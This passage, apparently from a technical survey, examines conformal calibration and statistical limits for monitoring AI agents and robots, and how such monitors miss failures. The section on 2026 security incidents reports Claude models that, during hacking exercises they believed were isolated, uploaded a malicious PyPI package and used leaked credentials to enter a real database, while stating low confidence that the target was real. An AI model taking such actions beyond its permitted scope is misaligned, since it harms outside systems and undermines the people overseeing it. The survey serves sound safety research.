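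Separating the roles seems to matter more than the conformal calculation. When the attacks or models changed, thresholds for each role stayed within the limit in all eight conditions, whether they were fixed or conformal. Conformal calibration helped when Rahman and colleagues recomputed the thresholds on new data, raising the share of conditions within the limit from 89.4% to 97.5%.

The limits also depend on how common attacks are. In the AgentDojo runs, attackers tried to change between 85% and 94% of target fields. If they tried to change only 2%, a 1% limit would allow half of the attacks to succeed. Calibrating only on attacked fields avoids this. In either form, the guarantee covers field values, but not the choice of tool, the order of calls or actions the agent leaves out.

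### A wrong file or a wrong recipient

Even two actions with the same chance of error, such as opening a file and sending an email, can call for different responses. Lin and colleagues argue that the decision to step in should therefore depend on the intervention advantage:

advantage = E[U if someone intervenes] − E[U if the agent continues].

U measures how well the episode turns out, and both averages account for what has happened so far. An intervention is worthwhile if its advantage exceeds the burden it imposes.

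Suppose each action has a 5% chance of being wrong, and asking a question takes half a minute and always prevents the error. Opening the wrong file wastes one minute, while sending the email to the wrong person does damage worth 600 minutes of work. On average, asking before opening the file saves 0.05 minutes, which is less than the time it takes to ask, and asking before sending the email saves 30 minutes. Once the email has gone to the wrong person, asking no longer helps, even though harm is now certain.

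KnowNo's rule doesn't account for any of this. If the planner gives the top option 95% in both cases and the set contains only that option, the robot acts without asking. Lin and colleagues explain that a threshold on risk is the best rule only if a higher risk always means a greater benefit from stepping in.

Intervening can also make things worse. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studied agents that received corrections from a second language model during a task. The corrections lowered success where the agents already did well and raised it by only about one to three percentage points where they often failed. These experiments measured task success rather than harm, so an interruption might still be worthwhile before an irreversible action. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues for including reversibility in permission decisions. A simple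 policy would ask the reviewer before every irreversible action, whatever the size of the prediction set, and ask less about other actions to save the reviewer's attention.

### The 2026 security incidents

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

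The exercises didn't use prediction sets, but a coverage guarantee could hold in such a case. Attacking the target is the correct answer in an isolated exercise, so a calibration set made from these exercises would label attacks as correct. A new episode would count as covered if its prediction sets contained the attack. However, these labels would be correct only if the target was simulated.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported three of the incidents and treated them as closer to operational failures. The later assessment cites biased reasoning and recklessness as causes, as well as the false premise. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model's reasoning clearly identified them as real in only about 1% of cases. Anthropic also reran the model from just before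 it committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without the stronger signs.

The model's stated confidence was no safeguard. When an investigator asked for the probability that the target was real, the model said 5%. It lowered this estimate to 1–2% when asked why it was continuing. Calibration could correct such estimates only if the calibration examples included exercises that had reached the internet.

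### When the bound carries over

A defender of conformal planning can reply that most of these problems come from poor labels or untested parts of the system. This is a good reply. Suppose the labeller calls an action correct only if it is safe in the real kitchen, given everything the robot has already done. Errors of perception and harmful combinations of steps then count as misses, so α covers them. If a covered episode can end in harm only through a wrong answer, a failed movement or a bad label, then

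P(harm) ≤ α + P(wrong answer) + P(harmful movement) + P(unsafe action labelled correct).

With α at 5% and the other terms at 2%, 1% and 0.5%, the probability of harm is at most 8.5%. Each rate is for a whole episode, so a person who answers 0.5% of questions wrongly could contribute up to 5% in an episode with ten questions. The engineer has to measure the rates under realistic conditions, with as many questions as the deployed robot will ask. When a request is dangerous, refusing it has to be one of the options.

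This seems achievable for the bowl and the microwave, because the labeller knows that metal is dangerous and the engineer can test the camera, the arm and the people who answer. It is much harder for an agent with access to email, files and the internet, because the labeller has to recognise every dangerous action and every false assumption about where the agent is running. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no solution within its intended limits and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet.

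## Can the outcome of a whole episode be bounded directly?

Judging how an episode ended is often easier than labeling every step correctly. An engineer can run the agent many times in a test environment, record which episodes ended badly, and calibrate a rule for monitoring episodes as they run. Depending on the method, the rule stops the agent, warns a person or hands the task over. If several harmless-looking steps add up to harm, the episode's label can reflect that.

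Such a rule can make two kinds of error. A false alarm interrupts an episode that would have ended well, and a missed failure lets a harmful episode run to its end. Suppose 100 of 1,000 kitchen episodes would end in harm if nobody intervened. The rule raises an alarm in 90 of the 900 good episodes and in 60 of the 100 harmful ones. Its false-alarm rate is 10%, and it misses 40% of the harmful episodes, which is 4% of all episodes.

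A limit on false alarms doesn't limit harm, because a rule that never raises an alarm meets it and prevents nothing. A limit on missed failures does limit harm, although a rule can meet it by raising an alarm in every episode. It also matters whether the limit is a share of harmful episodes or of all episodes. When few episodes are harmful, a rule can miss 40% of them and still meet a 5% limit on all episodes.

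### A test that can stop at any step

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) limits false alarms for agents that use tools or reason step by step. A second model, called a verifier, rates the agent's work after each step. Every check adds another chance of a false alarm if the rule is simply to stop the agent when the rating gets too low.

E-valuator instead compares how likely the ratings so far are in failing and in successful episodes:

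M_t = P(ratings up to step t | failure) / P(ratings up to step t | success).

Nobody knows these probabilities, so the program trains a simple classifier for each step to predict success from the ratings so far. Suppose 75% of episodes succeed, and the classifier now gives the current episode a 50% chance of success. The odds of failure have risen from 1:3 to 1:1, so the ratio is 3.

If the ratio were exact, the test would work like the bet against exchangeability described earlier, and at most 5% of successful episodes would ever reach a ratio of 20. An estimated ratio does not guarantee this limit. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore take a separate set of successful episodes, record the highest ratio in each, and set the threshold near the top of these maxima. Because the threshold is based on each episode's maximum, it covers all steps at once, as in KnowNo's multi-step version.

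With probability at least 1−δ over calibration sets, at most a fraction α of successful episodes ever trigger an alarm. This guarantee requires successful episodes to be independent draws from one distribution. For an overall false-alarm limit of 10%, divided between α and δ as in the paper, calibration needs at least 49 successful episodes. With fewer, the threshold is infinite, so the alarm never sounds.

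The table shows results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a false-alarm limit of 40%.

| Method | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings, no calibration | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, theoretical threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Raw ratings, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Of the two methods that stayed within the limit, E-valuator caught more failures. It can also save computation by stopping doubtful episodes. On competition maths problems, this cut the text the agent generated by 16%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49% because E-valuator also stopped some episodes that would have succeeded.

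No guarantee covers the 22% of failures that E-valuator missed on HotpotQA. If the verifier couldn't tell good work from bad, the rule would miss most failures and still meet its limit. Sadhuka and colleagues mention in a footnote that swapping success and failure in the test would limit missed failures instead. Every episode would then count as failing until the ratings provided enough evidence to clear it, and an engineer could hold back irreversible actions until then. Sadhuka and colleagues leave detecting harmful episodes to future work.

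### Calibrating on episodes that failed

A simple way to limit missed failures is to set a threshold on the monitor's risk scores. Suppose an engineer has 99 recorded episodes that ended in harm and wants to miss at most 10% of such episodes. The engineer takes the highest risk score from each episode and uses the tenth smallest of these as the threshold. If harmful episodes are exchangeable, the proof of split conformal prediction shows that the highest score in a new harmful episode falls below this threshold with probability 10%.

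But a warning is too late if it comes only when the fire starts. If a person needs five seconds to reach the microwave, the engineer should use only the scores from more than five seconds before the harm. This can only lower the threshold, so false alarms become more common. If the score rises only in the last second, the threshold may be so low that nearly every episode triggers a warning.

Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, include lead time in their guarantee. Their monitor works with any trained controller, and the user chooses how long before a failure the warning must come. They prove that the rate of failures without such a warning stays below a chosen limit if the calibration and test episodes are exchangeable.

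This guarantee does not limit false alarms, so they trained the monitor to keep false alarms rare. In small simulated processes, where they could calculate the lowest possible false-alarm rate, the monitor came close to it. They also tested it on a simulated walking humanoid and a quadcopter avoiding obstacles. As they made the test episodes differ more from the calibration episodes, the rate of failures without a warning rose fairly gradually.

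### Robots that turn images into movements

Vision-language-action models produce robot movements directly from camera images and an instruction. KnowNo's rule doesn't apply to them because they don't choose from a short list of described actions. Several recent monitors instead use the model's internal activity to estimate whether the robot is about to fail.

Some earlier monitors learned from failed episodes with every moment labeled "failure", including the beginning, when the robot was still doing well. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) instead label the moment the robot goes wrong. To reduce the labeling work, they first train the detector on automatically detected signs of trouble, such as successive movement plans that disagree, or unusually small or large movements. People then label only the episodes about which the detector is least certain.

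FailureSpot raises an alarm when its failure score exceeds a threshold that varies over the episode. Ma and colleagues compute this threshold from successful episodes only, so the calibration addresses false alarms but doesn't limit missed failures.

The tests covered ten simulated tasks, seven of which the detector had not seen in training. With the robot model π0, the detector scored a random failing moment above a random normal one 90.5% of the time on the unseen tasks, compared with 76.6% for the best earlier detector. With another model, OpenVLA, the better of the detector's two versions reached 66.5%, slightly below an earlier detector's 67.7%. At the detector's most accurate setting for π0, the average alarm came before the average failure, but the alarm could still have come too late in many episodes.

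Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, limit both kinds of error. Their detector, VLA-TuG, is a small network that reads the robot model's internal activity and produces a failure score at each step. The rule is to raise an alarm when the score reaches a fixed threshold. Using Learn then Test, they look for thresholds at which, with 90% confidence,

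- at most a fraction α of successful episodes trigger an alarm, and
- at least a fraction β of failing episodes trigger one no later than the moment of failure.

If no threshold passes both tests, the method returns none, and the engineer learns before deployment that the detector isn't good enough for the requested rates. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs on a simulated benchmark, depending on the target.

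| Share of runs that met the target | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG, false alarms | 100% | 40–86% |
| VLA-TuG, failures caught in time | 100% | 57–90% |
| Ordinary conformal threshold, false alarms | 57–71% | at most 21% |

The VLA-TuG rows include only the runs in which the method found a threshold, so they leave out the hardest cases. The ordinary threshold's guarantee is only marginal, so its results on familiar tasks are about what its theory predicts. Neither guarantee applies to unseen tasks, because those episodes are not exchangeable with the calibration episodes.

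Catching failures in time remains difficult. VLA-TuG caught an average of 68% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 39% on tasks that required a new skill, across false-alarm rates of up to 40%. On a real robot, the figures were 48% and 26%.

Limiting both errors also gives a lower bound on how often an alarm is right. If a fraction π of episodes fail, then

P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1−π)α).

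If α = 10%, β = 80% and one episode in ten fails, at least 47% of alarms are correct. The bound drops to 7.5% if only one in a hundred fails. A person who sees mostly false alarms may stop responding to them, like the reviewers who approve every request.

### Accepting a result or handing it over

Some systems wait until the agent produces a result, then decide whether to use it or hand the task to a person, rather than trying to predict failure while the agent is working. The error that matters for these systems is accepting a bad result.

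Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply conformal risk control to agents that look up documents and call tools. Each step gets a risk score between 0 and 1, and the score for the run is

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T).

Three steps with risks of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 give a run score of 0.32. The system accepts the run if the score is at or below a threshold, and otherwise searches again, refuses to answer or asks a person. A calibration run counts as a loss if the system would accept it and an audit finds a failure at any step. If whole runs are exchangeable, the chance that the system accepts a new run and that run contains a failure is at most α, apart from a small error from searching a limited list of thresholds.

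A separate alarm can stop a run early. It accumulates evidence that the risk is above the target, and has at most a probability δ of going off when the risk is acceptable. It therefore limits false alarms, while the acceptance rule limits missed failures. This leaves a gap for agents that act during a run, because the full run score is available only at the end, when the agent may already have done something like send an email.

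Opoku and Banahene set a target of 8% and then made the tasks harder than those used for calibration. The table shows their most realistic test, in which the agent searched Wikipedia passages and used a counting tool.

| What the score covers | Accepted and failed |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 35.5% |
| Prompt and retrieval only | 14.5% |
| Whole run, fixed calibration | 22.9% |
| Whole run, adjusted for the shift | 5.5% |

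Scoring the whole run was not enough to meet the target when the tasks changed. The adjusted version met it, but intervened in 86.4% of runs. The paper defines the 5.5% failure rate as the share of all runs that were accepted and failed, so about 40% of accepted runs failed. The test also used a scripted agent with fixed tools rather than a language model.

The same decision arises when several models debate a question. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues) averages the models' stated probabilities and computes one conformal threshold for the average, instead of calibrating each model separately. The system then follows KnowNo's rule, except that an empty set triggers a review.

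If the cases are exchangeable, the system acts on a wrong answer in at most a fraction α of all cases, as with KnowNo. In tests with three models on exam questions and α = 0.05, the rule held back 81.9% of the cases in which the models had agreed on a wrong answer, but no guarantee covers that percentage.

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to judge each case by similar past cases. After each of up to four rounds of debate, the system finds past debates in which the top answer had a similar average probability and a similar lead over the second. It computes a cautious lower bound on how often the top answer was right in those debates. If the bound is high enough, the system acts. If it is still too low after the last round, a person decides.

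The chance of acting on a wrong answer is at most β, which is the sum of three allowances: one for an unlucky calibration set, one for the remaining risk when the system acts, and one for information lost by describing a debate with two numbers. Besides exchangeability, this guarantee requires the user to know how much accuracy can vary among similar debates and how much the two-number description leaves out. The experiments simply set the allowance for lost information at 2%.

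Wang and colleagues report up to 84% automation with 96% accuracy, with wrong actions using only 9% to 12% of the budget on the datasets where the system acted. This low usage is mostly a result of how they set the budgets, since they chose each one so that wrong actions would use at most 10% of it on part of the training data. With their settings, the lower bound cannot exceed 92.4%, so the system can act only if β is at least 12.6%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, always accepting the final answer gives an error rate of about 5%, so the guarantee there allows more errors than having no rule would produce.

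### Stopping early or answering "Can't Answer"

An agent that searches for information also has to decide when it has enough. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calibrates this decision with a method called MiCP. At each turn, the model retrieves more text and answers the question 15 times. MiCP groups answers with the same meaning and measures how strongly the samples agree. If agreement is above a threshold, MiCP stops and returns every answer whose frequency is above a second threshold. If it reaches the last turn, it also adds "Can't Answer" to the set.

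Under exchangeability, with probability at least 1−α, the set should contain the right answer if it appears among the samples and "Can't Answer" if it does not.

The main danger in stopping early is that the model may agree with itself on a wrong answer and never reach the turn at which "Can't Answer" becomes available. MiCP therefore gives each turn its own error allowance α_t, subject to

Σ (1 − c_t) α_t ≤ (1 − c) α.

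Here c_t is the share of questions still open at turn t that the model can answer by then, and c is the share that it can answer at any turn. Suppose α is 10% and the model never finds the right answer to 30% of questions, so the right-hand side is 3%. If the model cannot yet answer 60%, 50% and 40% of the open questions at the three turns, then allowances of 1%, 2% and 3.5%, weighted by those shares, add up to exactly 3%. The split between turns is chosen by a search on a separate set of questions.

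The proof and the calibration procedure don't quite match. Suppose the system stops at turn one, but the right answer would have appeared at turn three. Under the theorem, this question is answerable, so the set should contain an answer the model hasn't produced yet. The procedure leaves such questions out, so it doesn't count the error.

Zhou and colleagues used 300 calibration questions from each of five datasets. Measured coverage was at or above the target in nearly every case. The number of turns saved varied a lot. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 1.8 turns instead of three on one dataset, while GPT-4o-mini always used all three on another. For the hardest questions, Qwen's sets contained 43 answers on average, too many for an agent to act on.

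### Harm from a combination of tool calls

The methods so far mostly define failure as a wrong answer or an unfinished task. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on harm instead. In its example, an agent reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. The email is harmful only because of what the agent read earlier.

Their system uses a fixed formula to give each tool call a risk score before the agent makes it. If the score is above the threshold, the system stops the agent and hands over to a person or an isolated test environment. To calibrate the threshold, Yu and colleagues run the agent without checks and record when one of five kinds of harm occurs: a privacy leak, or a harmful financial, irreversible, social or security action. They then replay the recordings at each threshold. An episode has a loss of 1 if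 any of these harms happens before the system would have stopped the agent, and 0 otherwise.

Conformal risk control then selects the most permissive threshold that meets the limit. With 492 calibration episodes and α = 5%, the system can let through at most 23 of the harmful ones, since (23 + 1)/(492 + 1) is just under 5%. If episodes are exchangeable, the chance that a listed harm occurs before the agent is stopped is at most α, averaged over calibration sets and new episodes. This chance is calculated over all episodes, so it depends partly on how common harm is.

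The share of episodes that contain harm can be much higher than the share of steps that are harmful. An episode with one harmful action in a hundred has a per-step rate of only 1%, but it still contains harm. When Yu and colleagues calibrated the per-step rate to a 5% limit for the model Qwen2.5-14B, the measured rate was 2.7%, but 13.3% of episodes contained harm, the same as with no checks.

G-CARB, the full version of the system, traces where the data in a proposed call came from and passes only the related records to the scoring formula. A call that only sends data outside scores 0.37, but the score rises to 0.99 if the data comes from a private record. At a 5% limit, the median threshold for Qwen2.5-14B was 0.58, which allows the first call and blocks the second.

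Yu and colleagues tested G-CARB on 984 recorded episodes from each of two models on AgentDojo, the collection of tasks with hidden hostile instructions. At a 5% limit, harm occurred before the stop in 3.5% of episodes for Qwen2.5-14B and 4.1% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen2.5-14B completed 43.6% of its tasks without checks and about 17% with them. The system stopped nearly every Qwen3-14B episode.

Tracing the data did not explain the results on AgentDojo, since a version that showed the formula the same number of randomly chosen records performed about equally well. Tracing did help on artificial examples built to require it. On those examples, G-CARB stopped every leak without stopping any harmless episodes, while a version that showed the formula the full history stopped a third of the harmless episodes.

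The guarantee covers only the harms on the list, and the program that detects them looks for exact matches, so it could miss a private record that an agent leaked by paraphrasing it. Nobody has independently checked how many harms the program misses.

### What happens after the alarm

An alarm doesn't prevent harm unless someone or something responds to it in time. For a deployed system,

P(harm) ≤ P(harm without an alarm in time) + P(harm despite an alarm in time).

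Calibration limits only the first term. Suppose that term is 2%, the monitor raises an alarm in 30% of episodes, and 5% of those episodes still end in harm. The second term is then 1.5%, and the total is 3.5%. The second term includes episodes in which the response to the alarm caused the harm, for example because the robot stopped while holding a pan of hot oil.

The time available to respond to an alarm depends on the definition of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as timely even if it comes at the moment of failure. In their simulations the robot model makes a new decision every 0.4 seconds, so an alarm one decision before failure leaves enough time for an automatic pause but not for a person to intervene. They show a few cases in which the system paused the robot, moved the gripper to a better position and let the model continue successfully, but they do not measure how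 often this works.

The limit on the first term also depends on the monitor not affecting the agent before the alarm. Yu and colleagues prove that their replayed recordings match live behaviour up to the stop if the system stays silent until then. The match no longer holds if the monitor first sends the agent warnings, edits its prompt or makes it retry a call, because the agent may then act differently. When a person corrects the robot and lets it continue, policy-induced shift makes the rest of the episode unlike anything in the calibration set, so the guarantee covers only the first alarm.

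Intervening also makes it harder to collect new calibration data. When the monitor stops an episode, nobody learns how it would have ended. Suppose an engineer recalibrates E-valuator with a 10% false-alarm limit, using only successful episodes that ran without an alarm. All of these have scores below the old threshold, so the new threshold is lower. After one update, the monitor interrupts about 19% of episodes that would have succeeded, and after two updates, about 27%. To avoid this, the engineer has to let some flagged episodes continue, preferably in a simulation where they can't do damage.

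Labelling the episodes can also take a lot of work. Ma and colleagues inspected 1,500 robot episodes frame by frame. Podolinsky and colleagues used a Gemini model to label 3,180 episodes for less than $50, but their guarantee then applies to the failures Gemini detects, at the times it assigns to them. Calibrating on harmful episodes also requires letting the agent cause harm in a test environment, and the rarer the harm, the more episodes are needed to collect enough examples.

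### What each method limits

In this table, "missed failures" includes accepting a bad result. Every entry depends on the assumptions given above.

| Method | Event whose probability it limits | Limits false alarms? | Limits missed failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | A successful episode ever triggers an alarm | Yes | Only if success and failure swap roles |
| FailureSpot | A successful robot episode ever triggers an alarm | Yes | No |
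| VLA-TuG | A successful episode triggers an alarm; a failing one triggers none in time | Yes | Yes |
| Conformal preemption | A failure occurs without a warning far enough ahead | No | Yes |
| ToolChain-CRC, acceptance rule | The system accepts a run that failed | No | Yes |
| ToolChain-CRC, early alarm | The alarm goes off while the risk is acceptable | Yes | No |
| *From Debate to Decision* | The set misses the right answer, which includes acting on a wrong one | No | Yes, for wrong answers |
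| Budgeted act-or-defer | The system acts on a wrong answer | No | Yes, with extra assumptions |
| MiCP | The set lacks a right answer that the model found, or lacks "Can't Answer" when it found none | No | Partly, since the set may also contain wrong answers |
| G-CARB | A listed harm occurs before the system stops the agent | No | Yes, for listed harms |

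## How small a probability of harm can calibration data support?

G-CARB could not have supported a harm limit of 0.1% with its 492 calibration episodes, however good its risk score. Conformal risk control adds an imaginary harmful episode to the calibration data, and that episode alone makes the average loss at least 1/493, or about 0.2%. In general, n calibration episodes can't support a limit below 1/(n+1).

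Without further assumptions, no method that lets the agent run after n harm-free calibration episodes can guarantee a probability of harm below 1/(n+1). Suppose that exactly one of n+1 episodes ends in harm, and that it looks like the others until the harm occurs. If the episodes are in random order, they are exchangeable, and the harmful one comes last with probability 1/(n+1). In that case, an engineer who calibrates on the first n sees no harm and has no reason to stop the last one. If the episodes are independent draws, the limit falls to about 0.37/(n+1), because a high harm rate would probably have shown up during calibration.

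### Three divided by the number of episodes

Both floors are averages over calibration sets. An engineer who has one harm-free set of recordings would rather know how high the harm rate could still be. If the true rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of n harm-free episodes in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n calibration episodes contain no harm, 3/n is a 95% upper limit on the probability of harm per episode, because a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time at any higher rate. A limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harm-free episodes, which must be representative of the episodes the agent will meet in use. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies learned by trial and error, uses the same calculation at 90% confidence and finds that 45 failure-free episodes are enough for a limit of 5%. At 95% confidence,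 59 are needed.

If one episode is harmful, the engineer needs about 47,000 episodes to support the same limit of 1 in 10,000. The engineer has to choose that number beforehand, because testing until the results look good understates the risk. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this problem with a bound on the probability of failures that testing has not yet revealed. The bound adapts as results come in, but the method assumes that the tester sees everything the agent did.

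Calibration-conditional guarantees have the same limit. The strictest finite threshold is the highest score in the calibration set. No calibration example scores above it, so the data support the same bound as n episodes without a miss. With the 400 scenarios and 99% confidence that Ren and colleagues used for KnowNo, the lowest miss rate they could guarantee is about 1.15%, well below their target of 15%.

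### A million episodes a day

If a service runs a million episodes a day, the expected daily number of harms is a million times the rate per episode, whether or not the harms cluster.

| Harm-free test episodes | 95% limit per episode | Expected harms at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 a day |
| 400 | 0.75% | 7,500 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
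| 1.1 billion | 1 in 365 million | 1 a year |

If a test as large as one day's traffic finds no harms, it supports an upper bound of about three expected harms a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To promise no more than one expected harm a year, a company would need a test as large as three years of traffic, again with no harms found.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does the same multiplication for language models, using three definitions of failure: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus failures to refuse, and both plus gibberish. The 9,000 answers from each model came from only 90 prompts. An engineer couldn't use n = 9,000 in the formula above, because a hundred answers to one prompt reveal little about untested requests.

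### What does a "reliability level" certify?

Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, proposes a deployment test that takes only 50 to 100 human judgements. The program asks a system each question ten times, groups answers that mean the same thing and picks the most common one. A person marks that answer right or wrong. The system's reliability level is then

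(number of right answers) / (n + 1).

GPT-4.1 correctly answered 94.6% of 500 school maths problems. The experiments used between 82 and 500 calibration questions per benchmark.

If the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, the reliability level, averaged over calibration sets, is slightly below the probability that the system's most common answer is right. Mouzouni calls each individual level a lower bound on that probability, but the theorem behind this claim requires the user to choose the error rate before seeing the data, and here the data determine it. With fifty calibration questions, a system that is right 90% of the time would get a level above 90% from about 43% of calibration sets. If a person marks 47 of the 50 answers right, the level is 92.2%, but a 95% lower confidence limit on the true rate is only about 85%.

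The prediction sets also missed their 90% coverage target on three of the five benchmarks. Coverage was 83.8% on general-knowledge questions, 79.2% on film recommendations and 70.7% on programming tasks. Mouzouni attributes the shortfall to questions for which the model never produced a correct answer, a problem that KnowNo avoids with its "not listed" option. The explanation is convincing, but it doesn't give users of those sets 90% coverage.

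The level measures correctness on single questions, not harm, and Mouzouni leaves agents that act over several turns to future work. Fifty perfect judgements would give a level of 98.0%, which still allows a service that answers a million questions a day to get almost 20,000 of them wrong. Mouzouni also warns that the models may have seen the public benchmarks in training, and recommends calibrating on questions from the user's own field. The test is sensible and takes little effort for choosing between models on routine work, but it has little bearing on rare harm.

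### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers ran into this limit long before language models. In civil aviation, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why such a strict requirement can make sense. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

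Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failing on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. The expected wait for the first failure is over a million years with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Predicting reliability from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs doesn't help either. For six experimental programs, finding the last bug alone would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

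Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by considering what an observer should believe after a failure-free test. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure should give even odds that the next failure will come within another t hours. To conclude after only a thousand failure-free hours that the median time to the next failure is a million hours, the observer must have practically believed that figure before the test.

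### What would reduce the number of episodes?

Simulation can produce many episodes quickly. If each takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies of an agent can complete three million in three weeks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers have made very long tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test environment and the program that judges the results can be trusted. If the judging program overlooks half of all harms, the limit on the probability of harm doubles. If one real episode in 5,000 ends in harm for a reason that the simulator can't reproduce, no amount of simulation will reveal it.

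Engineers can also test dangerous cases more often than they occur. Suppose that metal objects appear in 1% of kitchen episodes, and that only those episodes can end in a fire. After 300 episodes with metal and no fire, the upper limit on the probability of fire is 1% for such episodes and 1 in 10,000 overall, which would otherwise take 30,000 ordinary episodes to establish. The overall limit assumes that the engineer knows how common metal objects are and hasn't overlooked another cause of fire. Engineers can similarly calibrate a monitor on staged harmful episodes. If it misses at most 10% of harmful episodes, the rate of undetected harm is at most a tenth of the underlying rate, provided that real harm resembles the staged kind.

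*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from test queries to the far larger number of queries in deployment. It measures the probability of a bad output for each test query, even when that probability is tiny, and uses these measurements to forecast the highest probability for any query in deployment. This takes orders of magnitude fewer queries than direct testing, but the forecast holds only if the pattern in the test queries continues beyond the measured range.

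Testers can also divide a dangerous task into stages and start the agent at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a four-stage task in which the agent has failed ten attempts at each stage. They calculate how many attempts at individual stages the agent could make in deployment with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task stays at or below 1%. The agent could make at least 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. By comparison, forty harm-free runs of a whole task would show, at the same confidence, only that the chance of harm in one further run is at most 8.8%.

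The saving depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. In deployment, the agent's chance of passing a stage must never exceed its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. The agent must also be unable to skip a stage or find another route, and the test doesn't check any of these conditions.

Evidence from earlier systems can justify a stronger starting belief, but only if the new system resembles them. If a development method has produced ten successful systems, an observer who started with no opinion should still give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of falling short, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula for the probability of success, (n+1)/(n+2). *agent-risk* (2026) studies a related case, in which an engineer uses old logs to certify a changed agent. It proves that if the possible mismatch between logged and live behaviour is at least as large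 as the safety margin, no valid procedure is more likely to certify a safe agent than an unsafe one, however many logs there are.

The last reply is to limit what the agent can do. Suppose the robot puts metal in the microwave in at most one episode in 1,000, and a sensor that should cut the power when it detects sparks fails one time in 1,000. The chance of both is one in a million if the two failures are independent, but it could be as high as one in 1,000 if they aren't. Butler and Finelli warn against assuming independence without evidence, citing an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Measuring such a rare overlap would again take millions of episodes.

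A physical limit is still more likely than a second language model to fail independently of the language-model planner. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) recommends a safety controller based on a model of the robot's motion, partly because it shares no parameters with the language model. That makes it practical to estimate how often the two fail together.

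Software limits can also reduce the amount of testing needed if someone can prove they work. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines proof with random testing of ordinary programs. If a proof rules out failure on 99% of inputs, weighted by how often they occur, the tester needs only a hundredth as many runs. For an agent, the provable part would be something like a payment system that rejects any transfer above €50. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

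### Using a bound in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Marie Buhl and others in which early safety cases would use evaluations to show that a system lacks a dangerous capability, and later ones might use mathematical models and formal proofs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists types of claims and evidence, including claims that hold only under stated constraints and evidence from test results. A conformal bound would fit both of these categories.

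A company might want at most 2% of its robot's meals to go wrong and at most one episode in ten million to end in a fire. A few hundred labelled episodes could support the first claim. The second would require 30 million harm-free episodes, so the company would have to rely on the microwave's power cut-off and the evidence that it works. The conformal bound would limit only the rate of misses or missed alarms, and the safety case would need separate evidence about harm in covered episodes.

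The bound is also valid only under certain conditions. A safety case would have to state them and explain how the company will notice if they stop holding.

| Condition to state | What to monitor |
|---|---|
| Which harms count, and who labels them | Errors that people find when they re-label a random sample of episodes |
| Which tasks, users and surroundings the calibration episodes came from | Changes in the requests, the size of prediction sets and the rate of alarms |
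| The exact model, prompt, tools and threshold | Any change to these, which suspends the bound until someone recalibrates |
| The number of episodes, the confidence level and whether the guarantee is only marginal | Harms in a random sample of live episodes |
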